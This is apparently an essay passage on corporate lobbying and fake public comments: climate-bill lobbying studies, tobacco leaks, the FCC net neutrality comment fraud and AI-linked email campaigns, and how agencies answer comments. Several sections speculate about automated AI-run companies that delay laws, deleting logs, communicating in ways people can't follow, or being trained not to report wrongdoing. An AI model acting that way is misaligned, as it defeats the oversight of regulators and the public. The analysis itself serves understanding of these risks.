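The House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. The bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, but it failed in the Senate the following year. In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) measured lobbying on this and other climate bills by searching federal lobbying reports for terms such as "cap and trade". He estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion on climate lobbying from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9 per cent of all federal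 lobbying spending.

The spending rose and fell with the chance that a climate law would pass. It grew from $57.7 million in the 2003–2004 Congress to $715.5 million in 2009–2010, then fell to $153.8 million by 2015–2016. Members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills in 2013–2014 as at the peak, but a divided government had little chance of passing them, and spending was less than a third of its peak. Low spending may therefore mean only that the industry has no new law to fear.

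Companies that produced or used fossil fuels, together with the big business associations, outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms by about ten to one. This ratio doesn't compare the bill's opponents with its supporters, because electricity companies that relied on natural gas tended to lobby for the bill, those that relied on coal tended to lobby against it, and some corporations belonged to coalitions on both sides. Brulle did not try to measure the effect of this spending, and he noted that the House had passed the bill despite it.

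Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, did try to measure it. They first had to work out which companies expected to lose from the bill, without relying on the companies' public statements. To do this, they compared share prices with prices in a betting market on whether the bill would pass, which showed how likely bettors thought it was. If a company's shares fall 1 per cent, for no other apparent reason, whenever the bill's chance of passing rises by ten percentage points, investors expect the company to lose about 10 per cent of its value if the bill becomes law. Meng had already used this method in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* to estimate that the bill would take $150 billion off the value of listed companies, far more than the roughly $700 million that companies spent lobbying over it.

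Firms lobbied more when they had more to gain or lose. Meng and Rode used a game-theoretic model, in which each firm lobbies for its own benefit, to estimate that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passage from 55 to 42 per cent. Other researchers had estimated the global cost of the bill's failure at $467 billion, so the drop of 13 percentage points represents an expected cost of about $60 billion.

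Firms expected to gain from the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying than firms expected to lose, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago. Meng and Rode found that the losers' money was more effective. If a dollar had bought the same number of tickets for either side, as in Tullock's lottery, the lobbying would have made the bill more likely to pass. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, that the losers might have organised better, known more about the consequences or lobbied on related issues, but they lacked the data to decide between these explanations. The rules of Congress may also have helped the losers, since opponents can kill a bill by stopping it at any one stage.

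The 13 points are a model's estimate, because nobody could observe the bill's chances without lobbying. The estimate holds only if bettors and investors judged the bill sensibly and the model is right about why firms lobby. Share prices also give no direct evidence about unlisted companies. On these figures, the bill would have had a 45 per cent chance of failing even without lobbying. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* mentions other causes that commentators often cite: the Democrats lost their filibuster-proof majority in the Senate after Edward Kennedy died, President Obama gave priority to health care, and the Tea Party movement was growing. The study is good evidence that lobbying can noticeably lower a bill's chances, but it can't show that lobbying caused this bill to fail.

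Congress has not passed a national cap on emissions since. In 2022 it subsidised clean energy instead, through the Inflation Reduction Act, then cut back many of those subsidies in 2025. California has its own cap-and-trade system, so the industry's success in Washington did not extend everywhere.

### Which methods would suit an automated company?

Blocking laws would probably suit an automated company best. Few rules are written specifically for such companies, so at first they would be defending the status quo, like the opponents of Waxman-Markey. They might also need only a short delay. In version 1d, the fastest of Critch's stories, a delay of two and a half years, like the one Philip Morris won from the EPA, would last until it was too late for a government to stop the companies. In a slower version, the same delay might do little harm.

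Funding research as a distraction would also be easy to adapt. If AI systems can produce sound studies cheaply, any company, whether run by people or software, can pay for many studies on subjects that suit it. The tobacco industry's style of denial is less certain to carry over. Tobacco companies hid what they knew from the public, and investigators could eventually prove it. In version 1a, even the boards can't tell whether their companies serve humanity, so there may be no secret finding to uncover. Regulators would then have to act under real uncertainty, which the company could honestly cite.

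An automated company would be least suited to the banks' method of influencing officials through careers and friendships, though it could still offer an official a well-paid job if it employed any people.

### Would the human restraints survive automation?

In 1994 the chief executives of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified under oath to Congress that they believed cigarettes were not addictive. Less than a month later, according to the encyclopedia entry *Documents*, a box of several thousand pages of confidential Brown & Williamson papers arrived at the University of California, San Francisco. A paralegal who had worked for one of the company's law firms had copied them. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) used these and other papers to show that staff at the company and at British American Tobacco had studied the pharmacology of nicotine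 from 1962 to 1984.

A fully automated company would have no paralegal to copy its papers. Software is also good at reviewing legal documents, so even human-run companies may end up with fewer people who could leak them. Outsiders such as auditors, law firms and human owners could still expose an automated company, but only with what it had let them see. An AI system might itself report wrongdoing, and one that handled all of a company's messages would have access to far more information than any paralegal. But whoever controlled the company could train the system not to report, or replace it with one that wouldn't.

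Testimony under oath would lose some of its force with automated companies. The executives' statements did lasting damage because critics could compare them with the leaked papers. Congress could summon the human owners of an automated company, but they might truthfully answer that they didn't know why it had done something. The threat of prison for perjury wouldn't deter the software. However, investigators with the right to question the AI system directly could ask it the same question a thousand times, in different words and circumstances, and look for contradictions, which they couldn't do with a chief executive.

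People can also refuse to do harmful work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this restraint, because socially harmful industries could easily use competent AI workers instead. Refusal achieved little inside the tobacco companies. Some former scientists and executives eventually spoke out, but the companies found enough willing staff for decades. Kessler wrote that the industry's lawyers had "played an absolutely central role" in the fraud. Outside institutions could still refuse, as some universities did when they turned down tobacco money, for as long as people ran them.

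AI models can refuse requests too. If many automated companies ran on the same few models, a developer that trained its models to refuse deceptive lobbying could restrain every company that used them. This would give the developer considerable power over other companies' political activity, and a company could avoid the restriction by switching to a model that would comply.

None of these human restraints worked quickly. Forty years passed between the founding of the tobacco industry's research committee and the leak of the Brown & Williamson papers. Automation would remove a safeguard that was already slow and unreliable.

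AI-run companies could leave better written records, because AI agents work largely through instructions, messages and commands that a company can save automatically, whereas executives can settle delicate matters in unrecorded conversations. People also deliberately created gaps in the tobacco industry's paper record. The US Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* recounts how eleven senior people at Philip Morris broke a court order to preserve evidence. The court barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million. A complete log would show which options an AI system had considered before it paid for a study or opposed a bill. Investigators might even be able to test the system's intention better than most memos allow, by rerunning the decision with one fact changed. For example, they could tell the system that the study would find no harm and see whether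 it still chose the same course.

A log is useful only if it is complete, readable and open to someone outside the company. An automated company could delete its logs on a schedule, or its systems could communicate in a form that people can't follow. The reasons an AI system writes down may also differ from the process that produced its decision.

The tobacco companies released their papers largely because the law forced them to. Millions came out under the industry's 1998 settlement with 46 states, according to Smith and McDaniel (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million. The 2006 judgment required the companies to keep releasing their internal litigation documents for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

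The studies of mortgage lenders and climate lobbying also relied on a 1995 law that makes lobbyists report their clients, subjects and spending. If companies automated their lobbying, researchers would keep that evidence only if the law covered software. According to Brulle, a paid lobbyist has to report after making more than one contact with officials and spending more than 20 per cent of their time on lobbying. It isn't clear what 20 per cent of an AI system's time would mean, when one system can write to every member of Congress while it runs a factory. Legislators would need to rewrite such tests and require automated companies to keep logs that investigators can open, and the companies would have strong reason to lobby against both changes.

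## What happened when fake and automated comments flooded regulators?

Anyone can comment on a proposed American rule without filing the reports that the law requires of paid lobbyists. This makes commenting a cheap and often hard-to-trace way to put pressure on an agency. A comment flood is a very large number of submissions that one campaign organises. The names on them may belong to real supporters or to people who know nothing about the campaign, or they may be made up. Paying for such a campaign and passing it off as the spontaneous view of ordinary people is called astroturfing. Wherever investigators or reporters have identified the organisers of a flood, the organisers have been people, working for human-run firms or on their own account.

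### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted such rules in 2015, under President Obama. The broadband industry sued to stop them and lost. In May 2017, Ajit Pai, the commission's new chairman under President Trump, proposed repealing the rules. The commission received a record of more than 22 million comments before it voted for the repeal that December.

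In May 2021, New York attorney general Letitia James published the results of a long investigation into these comments. Her office judged nearly 18 million of them to be fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fakes, all in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old in California had submitted more than 7.7 million fakes supporting net neutrality. The office could not trace another 1.6 million on the same side, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. Fakes in favour of the rules slightly outnumbered fakes against them, by about 9.3 million to 8.5 million.

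The student, who used automated software, made up his commenters' names and email addresses, while the industry's campaign used the names of real people. One of its comments was in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier, according to Law & Crime. The Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports that two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, also found fake comments in their names.

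### How to buy a comment

The campaign began with a document that senior broadband executives passed around a few days before Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that Pai should be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". Broadband for America worked through several other non-profit groups, which set up their own web pages to collect comments. According to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*, these pages attracted few comments.

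The group's lobbying firm turned to lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for advertisers. About 80 per cent of the comments were supposed to come from co-registration, and the rest from ordinary online advertisements. In co-registration, a person would sign up on a website for a reward, such as a discounted children's film or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product. Beside the offer would be a request to join the campaign against net neutrality, and the company would turn each acceptance into a comment.

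Almost none of the lead generators asked anyone. Fluent, the largest, copied the details of people who had signed up for other things. When some of those people complained, it lied to Broadband for America and fabricated web pages that appeared to contain the request. Other firms passed the work on to subcontractors, one of which ran no sign-up sites. A company that had promised to place advertisements instead took names and addresses from breached data that someone had posted online in 2016.

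The industry paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million comments, or about 49 cents each. Writing the comments was easy, even in 2017. Most of the work in an honest campaign would have been finding people who agreed with it and getting their permission, which the lead generators skipped.

### Mail merge was enough

Jeff Kao, who had once been a summer law clerk for an FCC commissioner who opposed the repeal, analysed the text of the comments shortly before the vote. In a HackerNoon article (2017), he described a batch of 1.3 million pro-repeal comments in which hardly any two were the same. Someone had written a template with several synonyms for each phrase, and a program had picked one at random for each slot. A template with only 13 slots and three choices for each can produce 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, different letters. This method didn't require language models like those of 2026, which did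 not yet exist. The attorney general's investigation also found that one company had used a text program to generate more than a million comments, which may well be the same batch.

Kao found the batch by comparing the comments' meanings instead of their exact words. He converted each comment into a list of numbers representing the average meaning of its words, then used a program to group comments with similar numbers. This produced nearly 150 groups. They included honest form letters as well as fakes, since many real people send text that a campaign group has written for them. Fewer than 800,000 comments fell outside every group. Kao read a random sample of 1,000 of these and found only three that clearly favoured repeal.

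The sample suggests that very few people wrote in support of the industry's position on their own initiative. It doesn't show that 99.7 per cent of Americans wanted to keep the rules, because people who write their own letters to a regulator are not a cross-section of the public. Kao counted about 8.6 million pro-repeal comments in the 300 largest batches, slightly more than the number of fake comments that the attorney general later traced to the industry's campaign. The two counts used different methods, so the match is rough.

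Stigler had expected industry's advantage to shrink as it became easier for citizens to express their wishes. Online commenting did make it easier, and hundreds of thousands of people wrote. But it also let the industry fake the kind of mass participation that, on Olson's theory, large groups with small individual stakes rarely produce. From the totals alone, millions of people appeared to have commented on each side.

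Modern AI would have made the fake comments harder to spot. A language model can give each invented commenter a different argument, style and plausible personal story, so the comments would no longer fall into obvious groups. An agency could then rely less on the text to detect fakes and would have to check the names. The FCC checked neither the text nor the names, so better writing would have made little difference in this case.

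### Who paid the penalties

Three lead generators settled with the attorney general in 2021 and three more in 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) reports what each company supplied and what the 2023 group paid.

| Company | Fake responses in the net neutrality campaign | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
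| Ifficient | more than 840,000, from firms it had hired | $85,000 |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | $150,000 |
| Opt-Intelligence | more than 250,000 | $550,000 |

The six companies paid about $5 million in total, slightly more than Broadband for America had spent on the campaign. The payments were far from proportional to the number of fakes, since Opt-Intelligence paid roughly $2 for each one and Lead ID paid 2 cents. Some of the money was for similar work that several of the companies had done for other clients. LCX, for example, fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management in 2017 and 2018. The first three companies to settle had taken part in more than 100 other advocacy campaigns.

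The broadband companies paid no penalty. The attorney general's office found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. It also found that the campaign's organisers had "ignored several significant red flags", as Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports. The organisers had noticed and discussed these warning signs but continued the campaign.

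This chain of contractors protected the companies that wanted the comments. An automated company could also hire a firm that hires another, and its software might never receive information about how the last firm got its names. It could also do without contractors, as the student did. Its own records might then show exactly what it had done, but investigators would have no lead generator to question.

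### What the commission said about the comments

The FCC maintained that the fakes had made no difference. In its repeal order (on GovInfo), it said it "did not rely on comments devoid of substance", or on the thousands of near-identical ones that merely supported or opposed the proposal. It rejected calls to delay the vote because of comments filed under false names, and argued that the law did not require it to verify commenters' identities. It had also decided earlier not to apply its rules against false statements to rulemaking, because disputes over who was telling the truth might discourage people from taking part.

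Pai defended this position in an April 2018 letter to Congressman Michael Capuano, which the FCC (2018) published. He wrote that the commission did not make policy "merely by tallying the comments". He also said that false names had not affected the decision and that he knew of no evidence that they had. VICE reported that the final order cited no consumer comments. That fits Pai's account, but it also means that the hundreds of thousands of people who wrote their own comments got no more visible response than the fakes did.

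By December 2018, Pai had acknowledged that millions of the comments were fraudulent, including half a million from Russian email addresses. Fortune (2018) reports that he did so in a heated exchange with a dissenting commissioner and claimed that these fakes supported net neutrality. According to the attorney general's later figures, slightly more than half of all the fake comments supported it.

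The commission did make some use of the number of comments. The National Hispanic Media Coalition had obtained thousands of pages of consumer complaints about internet providers and asked the FCC to add them to the official record. The commission refused, partly because it had already received more than 22 million comments and reviewed the record thoroughly, so it considered the complaints very unlikely to reveal a problem that everyone had overlooked. It also objected that most of the complaints were unverified, although it had declined to verify the comments.

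The flood probably did not cause the repeal. Pai had proposed it before most of the comments arrived, and his party had a majority on the commission. Later changes to the rules also followed elections and court rulings. The commission restored them in 2024, under President Biden, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the industry's documents are good evidence of intent, but nobody has shown that its comments changed the rule. The industry paid for the appearance of public support, which is most useful to an official who has already made up his mind. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress, which had the power to overturn the repeal.

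### Gas heaters in Southern California

Local officials may be easier to influence. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board rejected two proposed rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee. The rules would have set sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30 per cent of heater sales in 2027 to 90 per cent in 2036, and charged manufacturers fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The district's staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

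Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times article carried by Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington that has advertised itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

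CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If each email came from a different person, about 4 per cent of those contacted responded, so the number of emails alone is not a sign of fraud. But the district's staff were worried that one email thanked their executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had written, and that several messages came from a single CiviClick address though they appeared to be from different people.

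Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff then contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails to check whether they had written them. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had written, and three knew nothing about the letters. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the emails were fake. Even if they had come from a random sample, the true share of fakes could have been anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample was probably not random, since people who find a strange letter in their name may be especially keen to reply, while invented people can't reply at all.

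It is also unclear whether the campaign used AI. The first press reports called the emails AI-generated because of how CiviClick advertised itself, though the Los Angeles Times noted that it was unclear how the company had used AI. Clevinger later denied that the company had used any AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. An adviser to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) records a February 2026 request for the state attorney general and the county district attorney to investigate. Neither office had opened an investigation by March 2026.

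For the board, whether the people named agreed to send a letter matters more than who or what wrote it. A resident who signs a letter they asked a chatbot to write has expressed a real opinion, but a letter sent in their name without permission is false even if a person wrote it.

The emails seem to have had more influence than the comments had at the FCC. Insiders at the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly affected the vote. Klink, who was advertising his own work, boasted in a sponsored article that "it made a massive difference in turning the tide". According to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, a blog post by someone who watched the meeting, many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One who voted no said that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". The vote was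 also close enough for a modest influence to matter, since two members switching sides would have reversed it.

But the board had other reasons to reject the rules. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed them, and some of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about the cost of new appliances. The federal prosecutor for the region had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. The gas company and its allies had also spread misleading claims about the rules. Nobody can separate the effect of the emails from these other influences, and even the board members may not know how much weight they gave the emails.

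### Complaints in other places

CiviClick had already attracted complaints in North Carolina, where it helped to produce mass emails in favour of a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to letters that appeared to come from constituents, and the constituents said they had not sent any. Replying to senders exposed the problem, but this check is much less practical for 20,000 letters than for a few.

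Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received emails against similar rules on gas appliances through Speak4, another company that advertises its use of AI. In March 2026, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that ten people whose names were on the emails said they had never sent them. Green (2026) later reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the oil company had given $150,000 to a group that critics accused of using AI to fight the region's heat pump rule. The group claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. As in Southern California, the opponents got at least part of what they wanted, but this doesn't show that the emails were the reason.

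SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes similar trouble in communities across the US, where apparently fake comments have opposed renewable energy and promoted fossil fuels. Local bodies have few staff to investigate suspect comments, though the Westminster councillors managed it in the Heaven nightclub case.

In these American disputes, the suspicious messages favoured fossil fuels, but reporters and campaigners have looked hardest at those industries. Individuals can also use the method, and with little organisation. The teenage student used a program to produce 7.7 million comments, almost as many as the 8.5 million fakes for which Broadband for America needed a budget, a lobbying firm and a string of contractors.

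### A counter that anyone could inflate

Most federal agencies collect comments through a shared website, regulations.gov. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the site, disabled a tool that let advocacy groups collect comments on their own web pages and pass them on. According to Harvard EELP's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025), people could still comment directly on regulations.gov. The change made it harder for both honest and dishonest groups to submit comments in bulk.

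In July 2026, anyone could still inflate the site's comment count with a single comment. The submission form let commenters enter the number of people or organisations they represented, and the site added that number to the total. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (presentofcoding, 2026) describes a test on 16 July 2026 using a proposal on how the government plans for wilderness on public land, which had received 310 comments. The testers submitted one more and entered 999,999, the largest number the form would accept. By the next day the site showed more than a million comments on the proposal, but visitors could read only 301.

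The test followed news reports that half a million people had commented on a proposed regulation from the White House budget office. presentofcoding concluded that most of those comments probably never existed. Reporters had reasonably trusted the government's own figure, because the explanation of how the site counted comments was on an FAQ page several clicks away.

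## Do regulators respond to the number of comments or to their substance?

An inflated comment count can mislead reporters, but it shouldn't change a federal rule, because agencies have no legal duty to weigh how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), former officials who had to read and answer comments, make this point in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* They also report that the government has closed the loophole that let one commenter add almost a million to the count on regulations.gov.

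### The duty to answer

Agencies must reply to any serious argument that commenters make. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them only to consider comments, but Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that courts came to expect a written reply as well, partly because a judge can't otherwise tell whether officials considered anything. In 2015 the Supreme Court said that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". Courts usually call a comment significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. Officials needn't answer comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long document. An agency must therefore give a proper answer to a single letter that finds a serious error in its cost estimate, but may need only a short collective reply to a million letters that merely oppose the rule.

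Judges sometimes disagree about which comments agencies must answer. A land conservation group warned the Treasury that a proposed tax rule could discourage people from giving up development rights over their land. One federal appeals court held that the Treasury had dealt with this warning too briefly, while another held that the warning was too general to need an answer.

Courts can block a rule if the agency fails to address a significant point raised in comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state lines. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but legal disputes had removed about half of them. Industry commenters had objected that a smaller plan would no longer be worth its cost, and five justices thought the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned reply. The four dissenters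 said only one comment in a very large file had raised the objection, and ambiguously at best.

### What a mass campaign achieves

The EPA clearly labels mass comment campaigns in its files, so researchers can check how it treats them. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues examined 1,049 campaigns on 22 of the agency's rules from 2012 to 2016. Each campaign consisted of identical or nearly identical comments sponsored by an organisation. They compared these with a sample of 417 comments that companies, associations and other groups had written themselves.

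The agency took the groups' own comments more seriously than the campaigns. In its published replies, it mentioned the average group comment 14 times and the average campaign three times. Adjusting for length, sponsor, type of rule and the EPA office responsible narrowed the gap to 11 mentions against three. The researchers also compared each comment's requests with what happened to the rule's coverage, strictness, deadlines and reporting requirements. The final rule matched the request on 42 per cent of these points for the average group comment and 26 per cent for the average campaign.

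This second gap is weaker evidence, because it lost statistical significance in one of Balla and colleagues' three models. Regulated companies and their allies also wrote 81 per cent of the group comments, while environmentalists and others who generally wanted strict rules ran 68 per cent of the campaigns. The EPA may therefore have been responding to who was asking as much as to how they asked. Balla and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of either kind of comment.

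Large numbers of comments have sometimes seemed to sway regulators. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed letting internet providers sell faster delivery to websites, then changed course after mass campaigns opposed this. In 2015 the head of the EPA told the Senate that 87.1 per cent of more than a million comments supported a rule on which waters federal law protects, though campaigns had produced about nine-tenths of the comments. But the National Park Service opened some of its waters to jet skis without engaging with the thousands of people who had objected.

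Politicians can take a large number of comments as a sign that an issue interests voters, and officials can quote the total when it suits them. The broadband industry intended its fake comments in 2017 to be used this way. The political value of a large total may also explain why a flood of emails seems to have had more effect on the Southern California air board, where members worried about their constituents, than on a federal commission whose majority had already chosen its policy.

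### Getting an answer and getting a change

An agency can answer a comment at length and still reject it. Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, used software to compare the meaning of the proposed and final binding provisions in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, excluding the preambles in which agencies discuss comments. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will hold up in court while keeping their freedom to choose a policy.

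There is also evidence that business has more influence. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Business also had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. This is the best-known evidence of a bias towards business in notice and comment, but most of it predates online commenting. It also conflicts with Love's result less than it first appears to, because even if two-thirds of citations lead nowhere, the other third could still lead largely to changes that businesses wanted.

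Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used AI models to break EPA rules into single requirements, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and to match 70,075 comments to the requirements they discussed. The agency revised 69 per cent of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of the rest. But the difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive among requirements in the same rule, perhaps because contentious rules both attract more comments and change more. Most of the revised requirements had attracted no comments.

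Fan and Yao's results are evidence against the idea that officials simply count the comments for and against a requirement. The EPA revised 62 per cent of the requirements that at least one commenter had opposed and 68 per cent of those that at least one had supported, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also found that where organisations outnumbered individuals among the commenters, revisions were more likely to change wording than substance. This result is tentative because they had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it.

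Agencies also seem more likely to grant smaller requests. Shapiro found in *When Will They Listen?* that agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters asked only for clearer language, and significantly less often when they asked for a different policy. Agencies replied in much more detail to objections to a rule's legal basis than to other comments, but rarely changed the policy in response.

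According to Tran and colleagues, a survey of 115 former EPA regulators by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne similarly found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. People may describe their past work as more rational than it was, but Kinnard (2026) found a similar pattern in one agency's behavior. When members of Congress commented on Securities and Exchange Commission proposals between 2010 and 2022, the final rules were no more likely to cite committee chairs or members of the majority party than other members. The commission responded more to higher-quality comments.

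### Who supplies the evidence on AI rules?

If substance counts for more than numbers, an industry could capture its regulator by supplying most of the substance. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea on AI policy. They started with the 13,698 comments submitted on 40 proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates, supporting documents, and comments under two pages, which were mostly short notes from individuals. This left 2,664 comments, and they used a language model to extract every source each one cited.

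They used a statistical model to compare comments of the same length. The model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length. Multiplying that number by each group's ratio gives the last column of the table.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length | Predicted citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
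| Trade association | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The types of source differed too. Businesses relied mostly on websites, which could be anything from a technical report to a company's blog. They cited 83 per cent fewer research articles than websites, and 94 per cent fewer legal sources. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups cited every type of source at least twice as often as businesses.

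These results weaken the claim that comments alone produce information capture, because universities, public bodies and campaign groups backed their arguments with more evidence than companies did. Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters, from four types of organisation, made 55 per cent of the citations to a commenter's own material.

Trade associations, however, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies. Companies may be leaving legal arguments to their associations, and those are the arguments an agency has to worry about if someone sues. In the same model, doubling a comment's length also multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business could match a university's citations by writing twice as much.

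A count of citations also can't show whether the sources were any good or whether officials used them. Many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to measure influence against. They deliberately left out mass campaigns, and their files don't cover private meetings or lobbying over legislation. They acknowledge that the AI industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. Much of the work in rulemaking comes before the public comments. Levin cites the law professor Jonathan Weinberg, who argued that writing a rule requires many consultations that the general public can't join, and that officials pay most attention to industry and other experienced participants.

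People ran all the businesses in this research, and only some of those businesses were AI developers. A company today may cite only four sources because staff time is expensive or because it expects to persuade officials in a meeting. An automated company that can do research cheaply but has no one to send to the meeting might write very different comments.

### From fake citizens to real objections

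Machines could imitate ordinary commenters well before the current generation of AI. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposal to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received, and Weiss then withdrew them. The people he surveyed could distinguish them from human comments only about half the time, no better than guessing.

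Language models have improved greatly since then, but imitating ordinary citizens more convincingly would still achieve little at an agency that follows the law, because most such letters require no individual reply. The duty to respond depends on what a comment contains, so the agency would have to answer a sound technical objection whether it came from a human-run firm using AI, an AI developer or an automated company.

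A single detailed comment can already create a lot of work for an agency. In its replies to comments on a rule about power plant wastewater, the EPA mentioned one comment from a New Hampshire electricity company 154 times. The EPA's replies on a single rule often run to hundreds of pages, and occasionally thousands. Expert comments have always been expensive to write, which limited how many an agency received. With AI, a company could object to every assumption in a rule, support each objection with its own data and legal citations, and spread the objections across many comments so that none was buried in a long document.

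An agency's legal risk grows with the number of significant objections it must answer. Suppose there are n such objections, and each answer has a probability p of failing badly enough in court to bring down the rule. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, the chance of the rule being struck down is 5 per cent for 50 objections, 39 per cent for 500, and 86 per cent for 2,000. These figures are only illustrative, and failures wouldn't really be independent, since a careful agency is careful throughout. Still, a company that wants to sue can pick the worst answer to challenge. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, note that the data and studies commenters put on the public record can later support a court challenge.

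This strategy has limits. A rule has only so many real weaknesses, and officials can group similar objections and answer them together. Judges may lose patience with a company that files thousands of trivial points. Nobody has yet documented such a campaign, and commenters have not usually written as if they were preparing to sue. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin hand-coded comments on major financial rules. According to Fan and Yao's summary of the results, most comments supplied information, and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress.

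The strategy would also be better at delaying rules than at rewriting them. Love's and Shapiro's findings suggest that agencies can answer hard objections thoroughly without changing their rules. But writing those answers takes time, and administrative lawyers have long worried about "ossification", in which procedural burdens slow rulemaking. An automated company that no existing rule restricts would gain from every month of delay. Its opponents could use the same method to delay a repeal, which normally goes through notice and comment too, but it would help them less where there was no rule yet to defend. Civil society groups already cite more sources than businesses, and AI would make their objections easier to produce as well.

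On the evidence so far, inflating the comment count with fakes threatens federal agencies less than large numbers of distinct, well-sourced objections could. No one has measured the effect of such objections in practice, so the argument rests on how the law works and what AI can write. It also assumes that officials will keep reading and answering comments by hand.

### Can agencies read with AI too?

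Agencies were struggling with the volume of comments before AI could write good objections. Marcum and Paine calculate that comments published on regulations.gov rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A few very controversial proposals attract most of them.

Several agencies now use or test AI to manage comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report from August, gives two examples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment.

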